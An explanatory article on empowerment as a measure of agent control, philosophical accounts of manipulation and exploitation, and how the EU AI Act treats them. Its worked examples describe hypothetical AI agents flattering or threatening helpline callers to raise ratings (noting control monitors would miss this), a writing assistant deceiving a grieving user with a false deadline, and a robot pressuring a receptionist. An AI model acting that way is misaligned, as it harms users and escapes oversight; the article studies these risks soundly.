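# Manipulation and exploitation by agents that maximise control

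## What does it mean for an agent to maximise control?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, based on what it observes. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots with access to someone's email are all agents. Control is the degree to which an agent's own actions determine what happens next. Some researchers build agents to maximise control over their environment, and other agents may come to seek control because it helps them achieve another goal. When the environment includes people, an agent can gain control by steering them covertly, which is one form of manipulation, or by taking unfair advantage of them, which is exploitation.

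Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximise the total reward. The designers decide what earns reward, and anything they leave out does not count in training.

Suppose a company trains a program to answer its telephone helpline and gives it one point for every call that ends within three minutes. The managers wanted problems solved quickly, but the program can collect points more reliably by hanging up on anyone with a complicated problem. Its goal is then misaligned, meaning that pursuing it conflicts with what the people affected value. In this case, the callers want their problems solved. The program can treat them badly without malfunctioning or having any ill will towards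 them.

### Measuring control in bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the standard measure of control, which is how much information an agent can send through its actions to its own later sensor reading. The idea comes from communication theory, in which a sender puts a signal into a noisy channel and a receiver gets the output. Here the actions are the signal, the world is the channel, and the agent's later sensor reading is the output.

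The theory's basic quantity is mutual information, which is the number of bits by which seeing the outcome reduces an observer's uncertainty about which action the agent took. It is above zero only if outcomes vary with the agent's choice of action. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An ordinary light switch carries one bit, because the lamp shows which way the switch points. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a switch with a dimmer dial. A dial with eight reliable brightness levels carries three bits. If every turn of the same dial produced a random brightness, it would carry none.

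Empowerment is the largest mutual information that an agent could achieve from where it is:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state of the world, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, where $n$ is called the horizon, $S_n$ is the state $n$ steps later as the agent's sensors register it, and $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p$ over action sequences.

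The definition takes the maximum over action distributions because mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and some distributions understate its control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, it almost always reaches the same state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit, which reflects the agent's ability to choose between two states.

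In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the resulting state minus the uncertainty left over for someone who knows the actions:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H$, the entropy, is uncertainty in bits. If every action sequence leads to exactly one state, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of states that the agent can reach.

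For example, an agent on a grid might be able to stay where it is or move one cell in any of four directions. In the open it can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only 3 cells and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The gap widens with the horizon. Over two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits) from the open and 6 cells (2.58 bits) from the corner.

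Objects also affect empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, put a box on an open grid and computed empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, the value is 5.93 bits, for 61 reachable cells. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, so the value beside it falls slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes, because the agent can also control where the box is. This gain disappears if the agent has no sensor for the box, because empowerment counts only control whose results the agent can perceive.

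Like the pushable box, a key can increase an agent's empowerment, though the increase may appear only over a longer horizon. Suppose the agent is in a long corridor one cell wide, with one free cell between it and a locked door and more corridor beyond. In one step the agent can reach 3 cells with or without the key. In four steps it can reach 6 cells without the key (2.58 bits) and 9 with it (3.17 bits), because the key lets it reach the doorway and two cells beyond. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) tested a similar arrangement with two rooms, a door and a key. The agent saw only the pixels of the scene, looked five steps ahead and got no reward except its own estimated empowerment, and it was not programmed with any knowledge of what keys do. Empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it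 up, and then it was highest near the door.

The results depend on the choice of horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent looking 100 steps ahead can get from any cell to any other. Every cell then scores the same, so the measure gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) also criticises the arbitrary horizon, and adds that counting final states misses control over what happens along the way. Later versions of the measure partly address the second criticism by measuring how much information actions carry about the whole path.

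None of these versions takes account of what the agent controls. Klyubin and colleagues saw this as a strength, because they wanted one quantity to cover sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account. Rank in a group already consists largely of influence over others. A person who takes the lamp's place and does whichever of two things the agent asks is worth one bit, the same as the switch. If the person does the opposite one time in ten, the value drops to 0.53 bits, as it would for a switch with that error rate. The calculation includes neither what the person would prefer nor how the agent gets them to comply.

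The formula also does not measure usefulness. A console that sets ten lamps in one action carries 10 bits, while a bolt on the only exit carries 1, so the console ranks higher even if nobody ever looks at the lamps. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue that this happens because the definition does not include goals, so broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal can score higher than the ability to reach every goal.

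### Having control and using it

Empowerment describes what an agent could do. An agent standing in the open has 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step, even if its policy is to walk north every time. The state, the way the environment works and the available actions determine this value. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training therefore cannot raise the empowerment of a given state. Training can lead the agent to states with higher empowerment, or bring its behaviour closer to the maximum.

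Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. It is zero for the agent that always walks north, because an observer learns nothing from seeing it arrive. It is one bit for an agent that goes north or south with equal probability, and the full 2.32 bits for one that chooses evenly among all five actions. It can never exceed empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) define effective empowerment for agents with a repertoire of skills, where a skill is a label that selects one way of behaving. Their measure is the mutual information between a randomly drawn skill and the agent's later state. They credit the distinction between empowerment and effective empowerment to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy.

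Agents behave differently depending on which of the two quantities they are rewarded for. Ji and colleagues use the example of a hiker on a mountain with many trails. A hiker who maximises empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, since every trail starts from it, while one who maximises effective empowerment keeps setting off down different trails. Most large-scale training methods in this family maximise effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues knew of no earlier work that maximised empowerment itself at scale in complex continuous environments.

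An agent also has to rely on its own model of the world, which may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) uses "objective empowerment" for the control an agent could in principle have, and "subjective empowerment" for the control it believes it has. An agent with a faulty model might, for example, guard a useless key because it believes the key opens a door.

### Why researchers reward control

The original motive was biological. An individual animal cannot learn from its own death, and evolution gets feedback from deaths too rarely to prepare a species for every situation. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed that organisms might rely on a general-purpose guide: "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Artificial agents also lack feedback when external rewards are rare or absent. In further experiments by Mohamed and Rezende, agents with no reward except empowerment walled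 themselves off from flowing lava and learned to evade a pursuer. They did not need a separate reward for survival, because an agent caught by lava or a pursuer has few futures left to choose from.

Another motive for maximising control is learning. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for novelty or for new information, but such agents can get stuck watching random noise, such as television static, because it never repeats. Static earns an agent no empowerment, because it does not respond to anything the agent does. Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, argues that seeking control and learning causes are nearly the same activity. On the account of causation she favours, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent that looks for actions with reliable and varied effects is therefore looking for causal relations,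 and an agent that learns causal relations gains control.

Suppose a lamp's switch is wired either normally or in reverse, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. Averaged over both possibilities, either switch position leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, so the agent has zero bits of empowerment. When it learns the wiring, it has one bit, though the lamp and the switch have not changed. In general, knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment and never lowers it (Salge et al.).

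They also caution that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore, which is in tension with the claim about exploration. In their description, it identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings respond. An agent has a reason to learn where ignorance limits its control, as with the lamp, but one that knows little and already has many options has no reason, by this measure, to find out more.

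Evidence from people, though incomplete, points in the same direction. Yiu and colleagues describe studies from the 1970s in which experimenters tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot. Three-month-old infants kicked to make the mobile move and varied their kicks. In related experiments, infants kept acting even when they only glanced at the result, and they smiled when they caused the effect but not when it happened by itself. The infants seem to have liked control for its own sake.

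One experiment presented 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three machines that turned one star into another. The first machine always produced the same size, the second produced sizes that matched the slot used, and the third produced sizes at random. When asked to make a star smaller than any so far, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the second machine, which was both variable and controllable, against a chance level of one third. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children divided about evenly among the three. Play is the condition closest to having no external goal, so the experiment is better evidence that people use control when they have something to make than that children value it for its own sake.

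A store of control can help an agent with goals that arrive later, but only some settings guarantee this. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with a finite number of states, higher empowerment guarantees at least a certain ability to adapt to a new reward, provided that all directions of reward are equally likely. The guarantee fails when some rewards are more likely than others. It also fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless for the new task.

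### How control enters an agent's behaviour

Designers can make control the objective, as Mohamed and Rezende did, by rewarding the agent for its own empowerment or a related quantity. Everything the agent does is then an attempt to have or exercise more influence. Variants of this design reward the agent for its influence over other agents, or for the control that a human user has.

An agent can also seek control as a means to another goal. If its goal lies behind a locked door, it has a use for the key, whatever the goal is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is the best-known attempt to prove that keeping options open in this way helps with many goals. Such an agent gets no reward for the key itself, so it would have no reason to pick it up if the door were already open.

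The last way an agent can come to control people is through a reward that depends on them. Suppose the helpline company notices the hang-ups and replaces the three-minute rule with the rating that callers give at the end. The new reward doesn't mention control, but it depends on the caller's judgement, so any action that shifts the judgement shifts the reward, and training favours whichever actions do this most easily. The program could solve the caller's problem, but it could also flatter the caller or imply that someone will lose their job over a low score. A program that learns these tactics has acquired control over callers as a by-product of maximising its ratings. Its empowerment may be very low, because it influences only whether a caller presses one or five, which is at most one bit per call, so a designer who monitored the program for large amounts of control would see nothing unusual.

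## When does influence become manipulation or exploitation?

A helpline program rewarded for callers' ratings can raise them by fixing the problem, flattering the caller or hinting that someone will lose their job over a low rating. A measure of control in bits does not distinguish the honest tactic from the other two. The tactics differ in how they influence the caller, and in who gains and on what terms. Philosophers have not agreed on a single definition of either manipulation or exploitation, and the leading definitions conflict on cases that matter for software.

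### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons relevant to a choice and letting them weigh those reasons. For example, a program might truthfully tell a caller that restarting the router fixes their fault nine times in ten. Deception means trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Coercion changes people's options instead of their beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) cites a definition on which coercion leaves its target only one acceptable choice. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint doesn't need to impair the victim's judgement, because handing over the wallet is the reasonable choice.

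Writers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but not all influence outside those two categories is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives examples that seem innocent. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of how the candidate dresses on other days. Manipulation also doesn't require a lie. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they describe someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by mentioning recent crashes that really happened.

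### Rival accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to exert a hidden influence on someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden, on this view, when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. A surgeon's choice of words can influence a patient in this way. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. The two figures state the same fact, and a patient who has heard only one of them has little reason to suspect the wording. *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with journalists' finding that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers when they felt worthless. The hidden-influence account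 also explains what is wrong in such cases, since people can't resist or consent to an influence they haven't noticed.

Open guilt-tripping is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be covert. When a mother sighs that she will just have to spend Christmas alone, her son knows what she wants and how she is trying to get it, and he may still book the train. Some defenders of the view reply that it is the manipulator's intention that must be hidden, or at least deniable, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious intention and no wish to deny it. Carroll and colleagues instead defend covertness by arguing that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. That does not fit the son, who still has the acceptable option of staying at home. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023)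 argues more cautiously that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can fail in cases such as guilt trips.

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an account that deals with the mother more easily. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. It is therefore a kind of trickery, and deception is the kind that works on beliefs. In Shakespeare's play, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, groundless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy. The mother tries to make her son feel more guilt than a missed Christmas deserves, which is manipulation even though he can see her doing it.

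Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether manipulation means inducing what the influencer regards as a mistake or what really is a mistake. A salesman who sincerely believes in a useless remedy is not manipulating his customers under the first definition, but he may be under the second. Only the second could apply to a program that has no view about which beliefs and emotions are appropriate.

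Emotional blackmail is harder for the trickery account to explain. Suppose a man tells a friend that he will sulk for a week if she goes to a party. He means it and she believes him, so her belief is true, and her reluctance to put up with a week of sulking is reasonable. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk grants that the trickery account avoids the serious counterexamples to the hidden-influence view, but he still rejects the account.

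The sulking friend seems to be applying pressure. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to keep on good terms with her. They concluded that manipulation lies between coercion and rational persuasion. The doctor did not coerce the patient, because refusing would have been awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so, and she did not rationally persuade him, because he did not act on medical reasons. But manipulation by misdirection need not involve pressure. A shopping app that puts a false "most popular" label on its most expensive plan does not penalise anyone who ignores the label. Most writers who describe manipulative pressure therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

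In 2025 Noggle returned to the problem with a theory meant to cover both trickery and pressure. He now argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces a choice against the person's own better judgement, as when someone gives in just to stop the nagging. It is doubtful that all manipulative pressure works this way. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone because a month of quiet really is worth the price has made no obvious mistake, even if the teenager nagged just as hard.

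For Klenk, a manipulator sets out to influence someone and is indifferent to whether the method reveals reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. He first called this indifference carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. His example is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. Unlike a deceiver, they may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but the truth plays no part in their choice of what to share. The sulking friend, the sighing mother and the false label all fit this account, because each method was chosen only for its effect.

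This account suits software better than its rivals do. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* applies it to the algorithms that arrange social media feeds, and concludes that they manipulate users because their influence is not intended to reveal users' reasons to them. But the account may cover too much. It could count a candidate who dresses up for an interview as manipulative, since the candidate also chooses clothes for their effect. A feed that selects only for clicks would count as manipulative even if every item were accurate and useful.

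The helpline program's hint about someone losing their job shows how much accounts of manipulation can differ. The hint is pressure even if it is true, and it is also trickery if it is false. Because the caller hears the hint, it is hidden influence only if the caller cannot easily work out why the program mentions it. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation whether or not it is true, because the program would have made any remark that raised the rating.

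Such cases have led some philosophers to give up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples, in which one person operates another like a mechanism. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of the influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable. Barnhill's approach is often the most practical for software, because an engineer can check for a false statement or a threat without first defining manipulation.

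Harm is a poor test for manipulation, because people sometimes manipulate each other for good ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. It seems plausible that the friend acts rightly on balance, and that an honest method would still have been better.

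### Rival accounts of exploitation

Exploiting someone, in the moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of them. The exploiter must gain something or, on some views, at least intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with young doctors. Insulting them is abuse because nobody profits from it, but making them work long hours for low pay may be exploitation because the hospital profits.

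The entry's central example is a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. The seller conceals nothing and the hiker agrees. She benefits, because she values her life at far more than $1,000. If she values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the sale creates a gain of about $1 million, of which she receives 99.9%. Yet the seller seems to exploit her, not the other way round.

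Exploitation can therefore be open, consensual and good for the person exploited. The hiker is better off than if there had been no sale, but she can complain because she is nearly $1,000 worse off than if she had paid a fair price. She still gets most of the gain from the sale, so a fair price can't be one that divides the gain equally, and each theory has to explain the unfairness in some other way.

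Alan Wertheimer judges whether a price is fair by comparing it with the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is badly informed or under undue pressure. A lone seller of water can charge a customer dying of thirst far more than that, and the excess is the unfair advantage. But not all pressure makes a price unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than someone who remembered, and the seller who benefits has done nothing wrong. A higher price would be harder to defend if a thief had taken the lunch or if the customer were starving. Wertheimer's account therefore also needs a view about which pressures are undue.

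Robert Goodin bases his account of exploitation on a duty to protect the vulnerable. He thinks exploiting people means playing for advantage where that is inappropriate, regardless of how they became vulnerable. If a hiker gets lost in the desert through her own bad planning, a rescuer who demands everything she owns still exploits her. This case counts against theories that require an earlier injustice, because no injustice put her there. A common objection is that ignoring the cause of vulnerability invites recklessness. If others must always refrain from seeking advantage when someone is in trouble, a gambler can take foolish risks and leave them to bear part of the loss. One compromise lets the rescuer charge a careless hiker more, but only up to a limit.

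Nicholas Vrousalis sees exploitation as a form of domination in which the exploiter grows richer by getting someone to treat the exploiter's power over them as a reason to act. Suppose a landlord asks a tenant to paint the stairwell and pays the normal rate. The tenant agrees only because the landlord will soon decide whether to renew her lease. Domination explains why this arrangement is troubling even though the price is fair. Richard Arneson objects that people often use each other's needs for gain without doing wrong. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, but if the price is fair, it's hard to see what the customer could complain about.

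Benjamin Ferguson argues that an exploiter must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be at fault for not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. He adds the condition about belief because any given purchase is probably slightly unfair to someone, and blaming one side each time would be absurd. Software that sets prices may have no such beliefs. On Ferguson's view, the exploiter would then most plausibly be the company that knew, or should have known, what its software charged and to whom.

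### Telling the two apart

Manipulation concerns how an influence works, and exploitation concerns the terms on which someone gains. Either can occur without the other, as these invented examples show.

| | No unfair advantage | Unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **No manipulation** | *Neither.* A tutoring program tells a pupil that it will give her harder fractions because she got the easy ones right, and she agrees. | *Exploitation only.* A taxi app detects a stranded traveller with a dying phone and openly quotes twenty times the usual fare. He understands the price and pays. |
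| **Manipulation** | *Manipulation only.* A free health app falsely tells a user that all his friends have already been for a walk. He goes for one, and nobody profits from the lie. | *Both.* A companion app tells a lonely user that it will "miss" her if she leaves, and so sells her a plan at several times the fair price. |

### Four axes for AI systems

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues propose four axes for judging an AI system: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They leave open which axes a definition should include, because each raises difficulties.

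A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Engineers can look for such incentives by drawing the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and checking which ones pass through a person. Training may not produce this behaviour even when the incentive exists. A language model can also influence people without such an incentive, by copying manipulative passages from its training text.

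Intent separates accidental manipulation from a pattern that serves an objective. It also seems to be the axis where descriptions of software are most likely to imply that it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by saying that a system intends an action if an observer can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how the action affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status, and that their definition does not excuse designers from responsibility.

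Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, gives a more exact test of intent, inspired by criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The test doesn't require deciding whether the system wants anything. A chess program that gives up a pawn to trap a queen meets all four conditions because it has other legal moves, receives the new position, predicts the trap through its search, and scores the outcome favourably.

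The test is harder to apply to a language model because nobody can simply read off what it foresees. Carroll and colleagues point to a behavioural alternative, in which engineers change what an action achieves and check whether the system adapts. If it keeps finding new ways to influence people when the old ones stop working, planning is a better explanation than chance.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is enough for manipulation. Some drop the requirement of intent, while others keep it and conclude that algorithms don't manipulate. Others take positions in between, arguing that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that the designer's failure to take care makes the result manipulative. Human cases also count against a strict requirement of intent. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty,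 and seem designed to, though she doesn't consciously intend this.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People may know that a system is running but not how it chooses its words or what its training rewarded. Carroll and colleagues find no general answer to which kinds of ignorance should count as covertness. Asking people whether the system influenced them is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

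The usual test for harm is whether a person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. The person's earlier state is a poor baseline for this comparison, since people change anyway, often for the better. A news service that corrects a reader's false belief has changed her but has not harmed her. It is more sensible to estimate how the person would have changed without the system, but this requires deciding what "without the system" means. For a feed, it could mean a random selection, a competitor's product or no feed at all.

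### An assistant and a bereaved user

Suppose a writing assistant earns reward for each annual subscription it sells. A woman whose brother has just died asks it for help with a eulogy. It helps her, then tells her that the free service will delete her draft at midnight unless she subscribes for £120 a year. She subscribes, but the service actually keeps drafts for 90 days, and the company offers other customers a £5 monthly plan, which is all she needs.

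The assistant clearly has an incentive to influence her decision, because its reward depends on what she decides. That incentive does not show that the assistant manipulated her, because it would also have been a reason to offer her the annual plan honestly.

To judge intent, the engineers could first compare users. If the midnight warning appears in 40 of every 100 conversations about funerals and 2 of every 100 about weddings, it is not random. The assistant might still be copying sales talk that it associates with grief. To test this, the engineers could train a second copy in a simulation where the warnings produce no sales. If the second copy stops giving the warnings but the original continues, the sales probably explain them. If both continue, imitation is more likely.

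The influence is only partly hidden. The woman knows she is talking to a program that is selling something, but she doesn't know that the deadline is false or that her grief triggered the warning. On the trickery account, the false deadline is enough to make this manipulation. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends largely on whether she could easily have found out how long the service keeps drafts.

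The harm depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have taken the monthly plan for one month, she has lost £115. If she would have bought nothing, she has lost £120, less whatever the service is worth to her. If it comforts her through a hard year, she may be better off overall. The harm axis would then show no harm, though the deadline was false and the price took advantage of her state. The four axes describe manipulation, and none of them measures fairness.

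The manipulation disappears if the assistant says nothing about midnight, tells her the true storage period, and explains that it offers mourners only the annual plan because they rarely shop around. She understands and accepts. Nothing is hidden from her and she believes nothing false, but the company still profits unfairly from her grief.

### Technical senses of "exploit"

Engineers and game theorists use the word "exploit" without moral judgement. In game theory, exploiting an opponent means profiting from their predictable errors. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, a player who always chooses paper wins half the rounds on average and loses a quarter, whereas choosing at random would only break even. A chess player does nothing wrong by using a gap in the opponent's defence, but the same skill raises moral questions in repeated dealings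 where the other person has not agreed to a contest.

In computer security, an exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. It may harm people, or protect them when a tester uses it.

In reinforcement learning, exploiting means choosing the action that has worked best so far, and exploring means trying others in case they work better. A program that has found a good restaurant exploits by recommending it again. This technical sense can overlap with the moral one. If the midnight warning has the best sales record of any message the assistant has tried, sending it to the next mourner is exploitation in the learning sense, and very likely in the moral sense too.

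### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans manipulation and exploitation as separate practices, and both bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

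Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. An entirely open practice can breach it, because the article does not require a hidden technique or an impaired decision. The practice must, however, materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Philosophers' standard example of exploitation, an unfair bargain that leaves the buyer better off, would therefore probably be lawful under this article.

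The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, protected people's vulnerabilities in general, "including" their known or predicted personality traits. The adopted text covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Franklin and colleagues had urged legislators to go further than the draft and protect the whole psychological profile, since software can infer traits such as suggestibility from online behaviour. They also wanted the Act to cover preferences, because a system could change what people want now and affect their behaviour only much later, when the link would be hard to show.

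The dispute over intent comes from the wording of Article 5(1)(a). "Purposefully" suggests that manipulation must be intended, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that the effect is enough. Franklin and colleagues would resolve this with the behavioural notion of intent from Carroll and colleagues, under which a systematic pattern in an AI system's behaviour could count as purposeful even if no human planned it. The Act's preamble states that a provider need not intend significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, likewise treat a distorting effect as sufficient, even without intent to distort. A stricter reading of "purposefully" would favour companies whose systems learned a manipulative tactic that no employee chose or noticed.

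Under Article 5(1)(a), the assistant's false deadline looks like a deceptive technique, and it led to a purchase the woman would not otherwise have made. But a court might well decide that £115 is not significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not list bereavement, so it would help her even less unless a court treated bereavement as a specific social situation.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries that a chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem trivial. The Act covers cumulative harm, but Krook doubts that it will prevent this kind. He also expects little from rules that make chatbots disclose that they are AI, because people form attachments to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a program, and there is growing evidence that disclosure can increase their trust.

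## How does an agent that maximises control treat other agents?

Empowerment is calculated the same way when part of the channel is a person, so the channel carries more bits through a receptionist who responds reliably than through one who does not. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore gains by making her responses more reliable.

### Compliance counted in bits

Suppose a hypothetical delivery robot can make four requests of a receptionist: open the door, call the lift, phone an office or sign for a parcel. It makes one request at a time, can see which of the four things she does next, and has no other way to affect anything. If she always complies, the four requests lead to four different outcomes, and the robot has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If she ignores the requests, it has none.

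Now suppose she complies half the time and otherwise picks one of the four tasks at random. The robot gets what it requested with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac58$, and each of the other three outcomes has probability $\tfrac18$. The robot does best by making all four requests equally often, which makes the four outcomes equally likely and gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the request still has 1.55 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the channel carries the difference:

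$$2 - \left(\tfrac58 \log_2 \tfrac85 + 3 \cdot \tfrac18 \log_2 8\right) = 2 - 1.55 = 0.45 \text{ bits}$$

If she complied nine times in ten, it would carry 1.50 bits.

Full compliance is therefore worth 1.55 bits more to the robot than half-hearted compliance. The robot might get full compliance by explaining to the receptionist that patients are waiting for the parcels, or by hinting that it will report her to her manager. Both methods count equally in the calculation, so a maximiser would choose whichever was more likely to work. The bits come from the receptionist's predictability, not her obedience. A contrary receptionist who always does the task listed after the one requested is also worth 2 bits, because the robot can request the task before the one it wants.

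People can also reduce an agent's control by going about their own business. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models a group in which each agent's actions are a signal to itself and noise to everyone else. For example, a light switch gives an agent one bit of control over a lamp. If a housemate flips the switch at random half the time after the agent has set it, that control drops to zero. The agent can recover the bit by agreeing with the housemate on when the lamp should be on, or by locking the housemate out.

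The argument for compliance fails when a free partner opens up more states than a compliant one. Suppose the receptionist ignores all four requests but chooses to unlock a workshop every morning, and the robot can reach 16 distinguishable states inside it. That gives the robot 4 bits. If pressing her to comply would leave her no time for the workshop, the robot would drop to 2 bits, so it does better by leaving her alone. But if she could do both, the robot would have up to 64 combinations, or 6 bits. It therefore has a reason to respect her initiative only when compliance would conflict with it, and only if its horizon extends to the morning.

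### Influence over others as a reward

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded agents for influencing other agents, mostly to get teams to coordinate. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses "transfer empowerment", defined as the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's later action. It describes coordination as meaning that when one agent modifies its actions, the other "reliably adapts". The fully compliant receptionist would get the top score on this measure. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a bonus to a team's shared reward for each agent's influence on its teammates' next states, and notes that an agent can "take control of" the others this way.

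Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a reward helps agents whose interests partly conflict. Their method compares what an agent did with what it could have done. For each alternative action, the computer works out how the other agent would probably have responded. It then averages these responses, weighted by how likely the influencer was to take each action. The average describes how the other agent would behave if it took no account of the influencer. The reward is the distance between that average and the other agent's response to the action the influencer really took:

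$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

Here $a^k$ is the influencer's action, $a^j$ is the action of another agent $j$, $s^j$ is what $j$ can see, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

For example, suppose the influencer moves or stays put with equal probability. Its neighbour goes north 90% of the time after the influencer moves and 10% of the time after it stays put. On average the neighbour goes north half the time, and the reward is the distance from that average, which is 0.53 bits in either case. If the neighbour went north half the time whatever the influencer did, the reward would be zero. Jaques and colleagues prove that, averaged over many rounds, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The agent is not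 rewarded for influence it could exert but doesn't. The reward resembles effective empowerment, except that the agent must act through another agent's choices.

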